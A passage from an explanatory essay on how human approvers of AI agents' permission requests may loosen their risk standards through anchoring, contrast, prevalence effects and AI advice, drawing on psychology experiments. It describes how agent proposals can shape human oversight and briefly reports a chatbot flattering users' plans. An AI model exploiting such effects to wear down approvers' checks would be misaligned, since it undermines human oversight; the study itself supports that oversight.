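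Even high reliability would not rule out a change in standards. It means that people keep roughly the same rank order from most to least cautious. If a hundred developers all halved their K over six months, their order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, but every one of them would be more lenient. To detect such a change, researchers would have to compare average levels over time, as Zhang and colleagues did with their unchanged idea.

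### Does choosing change what people prefer?

If approving an action makes it seem more acceptable, an approver's own decisions could loosen their standard even without false feedback. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over whether choices have this effect. In the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. On this account, people feel uneasy about the good points of what they turned down, so they persuade themselves that it was worse.

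In 2010, the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed that the experiment would give this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a developer's real view is that command A deserves 6 out of 10 for acceptability and command B 4. Ratings are imprecise, and on the first day the developer happens to give both a 5. Asked to approve one, the developer picks A because they find it more acceptable. On the second day, their ratings are likely to be nearer to 6 and 4. The gap has grown from zero to about two points because the first ratings missed a preference that the choice then revealed, not because choosing A made the developer like it more.

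Chen and Risen also asked people to rate the items twice before choosing. Between those ratings, the item people later picked rose relative to the one they later rejected, so the choice could not have caused the change. Researchers have since designed experiments that avoid this problem. Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined these experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis and still found that choosing changes preferences. The experiment by Kusev and colleagues also avoids the problem because they selected at random who saw false feedback, so the two groups should have started with similar preferences.

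A developer who approves a type of command on Monday will probably approve it again on Tuesday. Monday's decision may have made the command seem acceptable, or the developer may never have minded it. The approval log looks the same in both cases, so anyone who treats the repeated approval as evidence that the developer's standards changed is making the mistake that Chen and Risen described.

### Which standards are likely to move

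Preference construction matters most when the approver has no ready answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who judge AI outputs are particularly likely to make up preferences on the spot when the task is ambiguous or involves values. An unfamiliar migration script is ambiguous because the developer has to guess how likely it is to fail, how bad a failure would be and how much the loyalty points are worth. Small influences on any of these guesses could change the decision. Experienced database administrators have seen migrations fail and may have settled views about them, so their standards should be harder to change.

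Firm prior views offer some protection. In the experiment by Hall and colleagues, people noticed more reversals of statements they had rated extremely, although these reversals were larger and so easier to spot. Even at the ends of the scale, people missed 31% of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than others, so an approver's confidence in their own principles is a poor guide to how firm those principles are.

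Absolute refusals are probably the firmest part of an approver's standard. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, more than half of the developers said they would never give an agent root access. Someone who follows such a rule doesn't have to weigh the benefit against the chance of harm each time, so a series of proposals has less opportunity to influence their judgement. This is an inference from other settings, since no known study has compared how much firm rules and case-by-case judgements change over months of agent approvals.

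A rule also works only if the approver can tell that it applies. A developer with a fixed rule against letting an agent delete customer records may still approve a migration called "clean up unused tables", because nothing in the prompt shows that one of those tables holds last year's orders.

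## How a proposal pulls the judgement of it

If approvers are still partly working out what they will accept when they read a prompt, they draw on the prompt itself to decide. An agent that asks to run the production migration also describes the change, and sometimes gives a cost or an estimate of how long the shop will be offline. The developer usually reads these before forming their own view. The likely effect is anchoring, in which a number or option someone has already seen influences their later judgement.

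### Arbitrary numbers and real prices

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

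In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found something similar with prices. They had 55 business students turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price in dollars and say whether they would pay it for each of six products. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. Those whose digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, because the prices made sense relative to one another but their general level was arbitrary.

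An approver could be consistent in the same way. The agent's first request may set the level of all the budgets a developer grants, even if the developer consistently grants larger budgets for larger tasks. A consistent approval log is therefore weak evidence that the level is the developer's own.

Later tests support anchoring more strongly for factual estimates than for prices. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues' Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people and found large effects on all four. Each anchor was true (for example, San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York), so participants had some reason to stay near it. Also in 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which people named their price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that was not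 statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides still found a moderate average effect on what people would pay or accept.

An agent's figures are more like the Many Labs statements than the wheel's numbers, because a developer has reason to think the figures are informative. That makes them more likely to pull the developer's judgement, but it also makes it harder to call the pull a mistake.

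### From a number to a yes or no

A typical approval prompt doesn't require a numerical estimate. It resembles the first half of the wheel experiment, in which participants only answered "higher" or "lower". The anchoring appeared in the second half, when they gave their own estimates. An anchor can change an approval only if it changes something that the answer depends on.

One possibility is that the proposal changes the approver's estimate of the risk. If the agent writes that the migration should take two minutes, a developer who would have guessed half an hour may settle on ten minutes and approve it during shopping hours. In the signal detection model, suppose that reassuring descriptions make every proposal, harmful or not, look 0.5 less risky. A developer who keeps a cut-off of 1 then approves about 902 proposals in 1,000, including 15 harmful ones. These figures match the earlier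 example in which the cut-off moved to 1.5, but here the developer's risk standard hasn't changed, and with plainer descriptions the developer would decide as before.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured how far an AI's recommendations shift people's probability estimates. The 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then labelled the person "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the label. They moved most when the label contradicted a confident estimate and almost not at all when it agreed with one.

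Participants moved furthest when they had been almost certain, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule. Under that rule, evidence that raises a 50% belief to 67% should raise a 5% belief to only about 10%. A developer who is nearly sure that a migration is dangerous may therefore be swayed more by a reassuring description than one who is undecided. However, moving towards the labels was often sensible, because they carried information about age and participants earned more for accurate estimates.

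An anchor can also affect how much an approver grants, such as the size of a budget, the number of folders an agent may edit or how long it keeps its access. Suppose a developer would choose to allow $100 of computing time, and will approve requests up to $150 above whatever figure seems right. A request for $300 would exceed their $250 limit. But if seeing the request moves the developer's own figure halfway towards it, to $200, the limit becomes $350 and they approve the full $300. They grant $100 more than they now think is right because the prompt offers only yes or no. If they could enter a different amount, they might grant $200 and think they were being strict, even though they would have chosen $100 without the request.

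### How much of an AI's advice people take

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues tested how AI advice affects decisions about financial risk. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, showing them each product's past returns and risk rating. Participants then saw an AI's recommendation next to their own allocation and chose again. Half received an aggressive recommendation, which put 60% of the money into high-risk products, and half received a conservative one, which put 20% there. A cash bonus depended on a simulation of the final portfolio, so a riskier portfolio meant a less certain payment.

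About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations passed into the final portfolios, with a margin of error from 30% to 43%. The share was similar for several measures of risk:

| | Difference between recommendations | Difference between final portfolios | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
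| Money in all high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Money in the riskiest category | 20 points | 8.1 points | 40% |

After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their allocation, nearly all of them towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. They followed the conservative advice about as closely as the aggressive advice, so advice can also make people more cautious. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk without a detectable improvement in return per unit of risk. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no clear difference.

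Participants who were confident in their original portfolio seem to have moved less toward the recommended one, whether or not their confidence was justified. About 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But Choi and colleagues asked the question after the final choice, so some people may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

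The experiment shows that an AI's advice changes people's answers about the option in front of them, but it doesn't show that they adopt the AI's level of risk. To do that, they would have to carry the new tolerance into later choices, including ones where no AI has suggested anything. Choi and colleagues did not ask participants to build another portfolio without help, so someone who accepted the aggressive mix may have deferred to a supposed expert once and kept their own attitude to risk.

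If a developer approves an agent's proposal to spend $300 on computing time, but sets a limit of $100 the next time they choose one without a proposal from the agent, they followed the agent the first time without adopting its standard. A system that learns from approvals would record $300 whether or not the developer had adopted that standard.

### Estimating a risk and weighing it

When people choose differently with help than they would without it, the reason may be that the help changed their estimate of the danger. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) designed an experiment to separate how people estimate risk from how heavily they weigh it. They recruited 2,140 members of the public online and gave them descriptions of either criminal defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government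 home-improvement loans. Some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score for each case. Both with and without the scores, some participants estimated the risk and others made the decisions, so Green and Chen could compare decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

In the loan cases, the scores lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Lower estimates should have led to fewer rejections, but participants rejected 22.1% of applicants without the scores and 23.1% with them. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the scores and 18.8% with them.

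Green and Chen's regression results can also be used to estimate the risk standard. The perceived risk at which a typical participant was as likely to reject a loan as to approve it was about 69% for those who didn't see the scores and about 52% for those who did. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios (K) of roughly 0.45 and 0.9, so participants who saw the scores acted as if a bad loan were about twice as costly relative to a wrongly refused one.

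In the pretrial cases, the scores instead made participants less likely to detain defendants who seemed low-risk and more likely to detain those who seemed high-risk. Participants apparently did not notice the change in themselves. In both settings, those who had seen the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, even though they gave it more weight in their own decisions.

This is the most direct evidence that an algorithm's output can change how people weigh risk, but the participants who estimated risk and those who made decisions had different incentives. Only the first group earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to rely on the scores. If the decision-makers trusted the scores less, they would have kept seeing the loan applicants as riskier than Green and Chen assumed, and could have rejected about as many as before without changing their standard. Decisions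 about individual applicants did shift somewhat in line with the scores, so participants weren't simply ignoring them, but the difference in incentives could explain part of the result.

A risk score also differs from a proposal. In a Minneapolis Fed article about judges' bail decisions, the economist Alex Albright distinguishes an algorithm's predictions from its recommendations, which connect a predicted risk to an action. A permission request is closer to a recommendation because it proposes an action. The scores may have made people more cautious about loans by drawing attention to default. A prompt that mentions only what a migration will achieve might draw attention away from what could go wrong, but nobody appears to have tested whether that lowers K.

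### When the AI's answer is missing

Some experiments have tested judgements people make without seeing an AI's answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports several, with 1,401 participants in total. In one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were more happy or more sad on average. The correct answer was "more sad" half the time. After each answer, participants saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. Its answer was "more sad" for about 65% of the groups.

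Participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's, drifted in the same direction. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift, but those people's answers were also less biased than the AI's.

Participants had not yet seen the AI's answer to the same faces, so anchoring on it can't explain this. In signal detection terms, their cut-off between happy and sad had moved. But that is not a cut-off for acceptable harm, and participants had some reason to adjust, because the experimenters had said the AI was trained for this task. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning a system's bias can be rational for someone who thinks the system is better at the task.

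In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated the percentage by about 25 points, and 30 rounds with it raised participants' own estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large. So approvers may be wrong when they say that an agent has not changed their judgement, and the change could be an improvement.

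The AI kept answering throughout both of these experiments, but Vicente and Matute (2023) withdrew it partway through in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. In three experiments, participants sorted cases in a simulated medical diagnosis, some with help from a biased AI. When those who had received help then worked alone, they made the same errors as the AI. According to a later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the task was easy enough to do well without help and the AI's errors were noticeable. That study found that a warning about AI error reduced the bias people acquired. It also describes research by Kwong and colleagues on a group of clinicians whose decision-making changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions.

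Such carry-over could affect approvals. If an agent regularly describes changes to database tables as routine, a developer may come to see them as routine even when a colleague proposes one. The developer would then be misjudging the danger, but might accept no more expected harm than before. Each of Vicente and Matute's cases had a right answer, so their experiments could not show whether anyone's tolerance for harm had changed.

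### Picking up someone else's attitude to risk

Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, studied risk contagion, the spread of one person's attitude to risk to another. They had 40 people choose between a certain amount of money and a gamble, and showed the odds as a pie chart, which largely removed the uncertainty about the danger. In between, participants watched the choices of two others, a cautious person who gambled about 25% of the time and a risk-taker who gambled about 75% of the time. Participants' own choices moved towards those of whichever person they were watching.

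Participants could see the odds and never saw how any gamble turned out, so a changed belief about the danger is unlikely to explain the result. The result is therefore better evidence of a changed risk standard than the experiments on pensions, faces or diagnoses. But the choices participants observed came from a simulation that they thought was a real person rather than an AI.

The pull towards caution was stronger than the pull towards risk. Participants moved towards the cautious person's attitude by about 0.45 units for each unit of distance between that attitude and their own starting point. They moved towards the risk-taker's attitude by 0.07 units, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A replication with 61 people, who watched choices that real participants had made earlier, found 0.43 and 0.12. If approvers responded to agents in the same way, a cautious agent would tighten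 their standards more than a reckless one would loosen them.

That protection may not extend to approvals. In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues hid part of the odds behind a grey mask. Participants again moved towards the people they watched, but cautious and bold examples did not reliably differ in how strongly they influenced them, in either the original group of 56 or a replication with 62. Pan and colleagues calculated that detecting a small difference would take about 154 people per condition. Approvers are in a situation closer to this second experiment, because a permission prompt doesn't usually state the probability that a migration will fail. When the odds are hidden, however, the influence may work by making people more optimistic about what they can't see, which is a change in estimated risk rather than in risk standards.

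Participants also had to predict the other person's choices and could earn money for doing so, which gave them a reason to study that person's attitude to risk closely. A developer who approves an agent's commands has no such task. The developer also sees only the actions the agent asks to take, not the risky ones it considered and dropped, and so has less evidence of its attitude. Because Pan and colleagues measured participants' choices between rounds of watching, the results don't show how long the change lasts.

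### Where AI advice changed little

Other experiments have found little or no effect on people's decisions or opinions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. On average, those who first discussed the decision with an AI chatbot chose to give £25.80, those who discussed it with another person £28.30, and those who discussed it with nobody £30.40. These differences were not significant, although participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

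But the AI suggested an amount in only 64% of conversations, and its suggestions averaged £36.70, only about £6 more than people gave without advice. If the suggestions had moved decisions by 37% of that gap, as in the pension experiment, the average donation would have risen by about £1.50. The margin of error was around £4, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The suggestions were moderate because the AI adapted to the person it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for human advisers. An agent that adjusts its proposals to what the developer already wants would similarly have little chance of changing the developer's mind.

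An AI whose task is to persuade can have a much larger effect on donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The difference between the two studies suggests that an agent's influence depends a good deal on whether it merely requests an action or argues for it.

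Small, hidden influences do not necessarily add up over time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy. After eight weeks, these participants' opinions had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. This counts against the idea that exposure to an AI's preferences is enough to gradually change a person's own. However, the chatbot made its arguments only when the policy came up naturally, so some participants may have rarely seen them, whereas a developer may answer dozens of permission prompts in a day.

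Permission prompts are also overt, but most are only a few words long and make no argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with AI models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, and between 36% and 42% of one model's immediate effect remained a month later. When an agent explains why a migration can't wait, answers the developer's objections and asks again, the exchange is closer to those conversations than to a prompt for permission to run `npm test`.

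## How a run of proposals changes what looks risky

The developer approves the migration late in the afternoon, after many other requests. It may look fairly tame if the agent has spent the day asking to delete old backups and open the firewall, but alarming if the earlier requests were all spelling corrections. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which the items around something make it seem milder or more extreme. After a run of high-risk proposals, contrast should make the next one seem less risky, whereas anchoring would pull the judgement of its risk up towards theirs.

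### Place in the range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed a formula for such effects, called range-frequency theory. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the judgement of an item, J, as a weighted average:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's place in the range, from 0 for the lowest item in the set to 1 for the highest. F is its rank, expressed as the share of the other items below it. The weight w sets how much the range counts compared with the rank, and Pollock puts its usual value at about 0.5.

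Suppose an agent proposes an action with a risk of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the approver rejects anything with a J above 0.6. The answer depends on the other four proposals:

| Risks of the five proposals | R for the action at 50 | F | J | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 | Reject |
| 10, 50, 70, 80, 90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Approve |
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.597 | Approve |

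In the first row, the action's risk of 50 is four fifths of the way from 10 to 60, and three of the other four proposals are less risky. In the second row, the action is halfway up the range and only one other proposal is less risky, so the approver accepts what they would otherwise have refused. The third row is the same as the first except that the riskiest proposal has a risk of 100 instead of 60. That proposal stretches the range enough that the approver accepts the action at 50, even if they refuse the one at 100.

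The approval rate would not reveal that the approver now accepts riskier proposals. They reject two of the five proposals in the first set and the three riskiest in the second, which makes them look stricter even though the highest risk they accept has risen from 30 to 50. If they had kept refusing everything at 50 or above, they would have rejected four proposals in the second set.

In one of Parducci's experiments, participants won small sums by turning over cards and rated how satisfying each win was. Everyone's wins averaged 14 cents, but one group's ran from 1 to 21 cents, with larger sums more common, and the other's from 7 to 27 cents, with smaller sums more common. The first group's average rating was 4.5 out of 7, and the second's was 3.4. With w at 0.5, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

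Parducci also lists ten comparisons from experiments on judgments such as the size of squares and the sweetness of drinks. In all ten, people gave an item near the middle a lower rating when high values were common. The difference ranged from 0.11 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap of 0.40 between the first two rows of the table is near the top of that range.

However, these were ratings, and an approver has to make a decision. Parducci points out that people may prefer every outcome in one set to every outcome in another and still get less pleasure from the set they prefer. Similarly, a developer might describe a migration as mild compared with the day's other proposals and still refuse it.

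### When unethical proposals become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and press "approve" or "reject" for 240 short research proposals, a task that resembles a long series of permission prompts. The researchers used earlier scores from online raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ethical proposal would ask volunteers to list cities they wanted to visit. An ambiguous one would give them a plant, described as a remedy for itching, that would actually make them itch.

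A third of the first 96 proposals were unethical. The share then stayed the same for half the students and fell in steps for the others, to about 4% for the last 72 proposals. Students who saw the share fall rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start, while the other students were as likely to reject them as before. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that when examples of a category become rare, people expand the category to include cases they used to leave out.

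A changed belief about the danger is unlikely to explain the result, because each proposal described what would happen to the volunteers. And if the falling share of unethical proposals had made the students trust the researchers more, they would have approved more proposals. But some students may have felt that an ethics board ought to reject something, and their decisions affected no real volunteers.

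The same paper reports six other experiments, five of them with dots that ranged from purple to blue:

| What students judged | Number of students | What the experimenters changed | Effect on later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether dots were blue | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | More dots called blue |
| Whether dots were blue | 39 | The same fall, with a warning that it would happen | More dots called blue |
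| Whether dots were blue | 91 | The same fall, with instructions to stay consistent and a prize for some | More dots called blue |
| Whether dots were blue | 37 | The same fall, either gradual or sudden | More dots called blue |
| Whether dots were blue | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Fewer dots called blue |
| Whether faces were threatening | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | More faces called threatening |

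The gradual and sudden falls had almost the same effect, with estimates of 15.9 and 15.3 in the researchers' statistical model. So an approver's judgement might shift soon after a change of agent or task, without months of drift.

Telling students to answer consistently did not reduce the effect, which was estimated at 22.0 without the instruction and 27.8 with it. When the researchers also offered a prize for consistency, the estimate fell to 15.3, but the effect was still clear. The prize was only $10 for each of the five most consistent participants, so a larger one might have reduced the effect further.

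Only one of the seven experiments made the thing people were looking for more common, and it matters most for the claim about agents. If people call fewer dots blue as blue dots become more common, approvers might call fewer actions dangerous as dangerous ones become more common. But the experiment had 22 participants, and Levari and colleagues did not repeat it with faces or research proposals.

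### Why people also miss rare targets

Other research on rare targets suggests the opposite effect. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, people missed a much larger proportion of the weapons. Researchers have found this low-prevalence effect among radiologists and airport screeners too.

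If the low-prevalence effect applies, an approver who works with a safer agent will let through a larger share of its harmful proposals. If concept change applies, the approver will instead catch more of them, but will also refuse more harmless ones.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that when blue dots become rare, the direction in which people's judgements shift can depend on whether they are told if their answers were right. They analysed data from 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and another 600 without it. In each set, blue dots made up half of the first 200 and a tenth of the rest. Once blue dots were rare, people called more dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier experiments, but fewer with it. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others stayed about the same, so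 the main change was in how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback watch their mistakes, while people without it watch how often they answer "blue". Suppose someone gets 10% of blue dots and 10% of purple dots wrong. When 100 of 200 dots are blue, they miss 10 blue dots and wrongly call 10 purple dots blue. When only 20 of the 200 are blue, they miss 2 and wrongly call 18 purple dots blue. With feedback, they see that nearly all their mistakes come from saying "blue" too often, so they say it less. Without feedback, they notice only that their "blue" answers have dropped from 100 to 36. They may suspect that they have become too strict and start calling doubtful dots blue.

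People who had done the feedback condition first still needed stronger evidence to call a dot blue after the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, and feedback again made them report fewer of the rare shapes. Those who started without feedback expanded the category when its members became rare, but those who had already received it did not.

When people received feedback, they also failed to report some of the most obvious targets. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may answer too quickly when targets are rare, in addition to moving their cut-off. An approver who has learned that harmful proposals are rare might similarly approve an obviously destructive command.

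The effect of feedback extends to professional work. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became less willing to report a blast cell when the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's cut-off for reporting one changed significantly, so the expansion Levari and colleagues had found did not appear.

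In a review of earlier research, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that people miss more rare targets if they already know how rare the targets are, even without feedback. An approver who has read that most agent commands are harmless might become more lenient for that reason alone. They also conclude that the low-prevalence effect is more consistent than concept change. Concept change is strongest when people have no feedback, no knowledge of how common the target is and no clear definition of it.

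In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, participants searched for a letter T among Ls, a task with a clear right answer. The 106 people who got feedback missed more Ts when Ts were rare. The 98 who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses, but they more often reported a T that was not there.

### How well concept change holds up

Range-frequency theory offers an explanation of concept change. In the ethics-board experiment, the three types of proposal were equally common at first, so a typical ambiguous proposal ranked in the middle, with an F of 0.5. Unethical proposals later fell to 4%. If the other two types then made up 48% each, a typical ambiguous proposal ranked above all the ethical ones and half of the ambiguous ones, which gives an F of 0.72. The range stayed the same because a few unethical proposals remained, so with w at 0.5,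 the ambiguous proposal's J rose by 0.11 even though the proposal itself had not changed.

If this explanation is right, making the remaining unethical proposals more extreme should cancel the effect, because it would lower an ambiguous proposal's place in the range. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that Levari tested this idea in 2022 and found that widening the range reduced or removed the effect. Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, replicated the effect in two experiments with coloured dots. Range-frequency theory predicted its size and timing, as did a rival theory in which people keep adjusting their cut-off in response to what they have recently seen.

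Mühlbauer also asked people how similar the colours looked, without asking them to name any. Their answers still depended on which colours were common, which suggests that the mix of items people see can change how the items look as well as which label people choose. So after many dangerous requests, a migration might look less likely to lose data even though the developer's risk standard hasn't changed.

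The most direct follow-up to the ethics-board experiment tested judgments of mental illness. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, showed 138 students 240 short descriptions of a person's behaviour and asked whether each was part of a mental illness. For some students, clear cases became rarer on almost the same schedule as the unethical proposals had. These students became more likely to call behaviour a sign of illness than students who saw a steady mix. But the effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers calculated that a study of this size had about a 65% chance of detecting it. They say it is important for future research to test the opposite change, in which clear cases become more common.

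Other attempts have had mixed results. In a 2022 experiment by Sean Devine and colleagues, 419 young women became more likely to judge other women's bodies as overweight when thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, repeated the procedure with 201 women in 2024 and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. It does not treat this as strong evidence against the original result, because the procedure showed few bodies of the sizes most likely to be affected. The effect may also depend on what people are judging, since Albrecht and Spektor report that it has appeared for women's bodies but not for men's.

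Even the original experiment with dots has not always shown the effect. In a March 2026 note on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, which seeks volunteers to repeat the research, a researcher reports reproducing the published result from the original data. However, a student they supervised did not find the effect with new participants online. The effect is probably real for colours but less dependable than the seven successful experiments suggest, and there is less evidence for it in complex judgements, such as those about ethics.

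People also differ in how much their judgements shift. According to *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, older people shift less than younger ones when judging both dots and ethics. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger had 81 people sort fictional characters. Those who were more confident before the target became rare mistook fewer other characters for targets afterwards. This fits the earlier suggestion that experienced database administrators are harder to influence, though the study measured confidence and did not try to change it.

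### Judges with mild and serious caseloads

Leibovitch (2016), in *Relative Judgments*, used sentencing data to compare judges who had been randomly assigned different mixes of cases. Judges treated a case more leniently when the rest of their caseload was serious, and more severely when the rest was mild. Leibovitch (2017), in *Punishing on a Curve*, reports the same pattern in sentences for a given offence. These studies are the best real-world evidence that exposure to worse cases makes people more lenient, although a judge who gives a shorter sentence is not accepting a risk in the way an approver does.

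Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, found the opposite of a contrast effect after a single extreme case. The data cover 117,915 sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois. In the ten days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, judges gave other defendants sentences that were 97 days (13%) longer on average. A contrast effect should have made the other crimes look milder and the sentences shorter. Srinivasan thinks anchoring is a plausible explanation, because the long murder sentence may pull up the sentences that follow.

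The two findings are compatible if a judge's usual mix of cases sets the general level of severity and a recent, memorable case shifts it for a few days. It may also matter whether the decision is a number, like a sentence, or a yes or no, like an approval. Srinivasan cites research by Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue on asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, whose successive decisions tended to alternate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other due, but a contrast effect would predict the same pattern. So contrast may have more influence on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a developer approves a migration, and anchoring may have more influence on numerical ones, such as how large a budget they grant.

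### A riskier or safer agent

For agents, the predictions depend on what the approver can learn:

| Change in the agent's proposals | If the approver only compares proposals with one another | If the approver learns how many are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful ones become more common | Approves more borderline actions | Approves fewer borderline actions |
| Harmful ones become rarer | Approves fewer borderline actions | Approves more borderline actions |

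The last column also shows what a consistent approver should do. In the signal detection example from the first section, an approver with a cost ratio K of 19 sets the cut-off at 1 when 5% of proposals are harmful. If the share rises to 20%, the best cut-off falls to about 0.22, and the approver lets through about 8 harmful actions per 1,000 proposals. If the approver instead judges each proposal against the average one, the cut-off rises from 1 to 1.3, because the average perceived risk rises by 0.3 as harmful proposals become more common. The approver then lets through about 48 harmful actions per 1,000 proposals.

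This difference could help distinguish a changed risk standard from justified trust. Either can make an approver more lenient when an agent becomes safer. But if an agent becomes riskier and the approver starts accepting borderline actions they used to refuse, justified trust can't be the reason, because a well-founded belief about the agent should have made them stricter.

No known study has tested whether a riskier stream of agent proposals has this loosening effect. The evidence for it comes from 22 students judging dots, judges' sentencing decisions and range-frequency experiments on ratings. It's unclear which proposals an approver would compare. An afternoon of firewall requests would not influence a developer who judges migrations only against other migrations. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, so they don't show whether the effect would last until the next morning.

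In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, which provides the best available data on agent approvals, people refused the planted dangerous command less often late in a session than early on. This doesn't fit the prediction that a safer stream of proposals makes approvers stricter. If contrast had been the main influence, a long run of ordinary requests should have made the dangerous one stand out. However, concept change mostly affects ambiguous items, and the planted commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Contrast might still have made people stricter about borderline commands, which the test did not include.

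In ordinary work, developers get feedback only on the proposals they approve. Out of 1,000 proposals in the first section's starting example, the developer refuses 151 harmless ones and approves 8 harmful ones. Full feedback would show them that most of their mistakes are needless refusals, which should make them more lenient. But a developer who refuses a migration never finds out whether it would have worked. Of the 807 actions they approve, 799 cause no harm, and the other 8 may cause damage that nobody notices for weeks. Those 8 failures should make the developer stricter if they come to light, while the long run of successes could make them more lenient. Lyu and colleagues did not test delayed or incomplete feedback in their experiments with dots and shapes, so their results don't show which influence would be stronger.

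## Defaults, standing permissions and habituation

Anchoring and contrast can change an approval only if the developer looks at the proposal and judges it, which often doesn't happen. A preset option may let an action go ahead unless the developer steps in, or the developer may answer a familiar prompt by habit. Either way, risky actions can get through more often even though the developer's risk standard hasn't changed.

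### Why people keep a preset option

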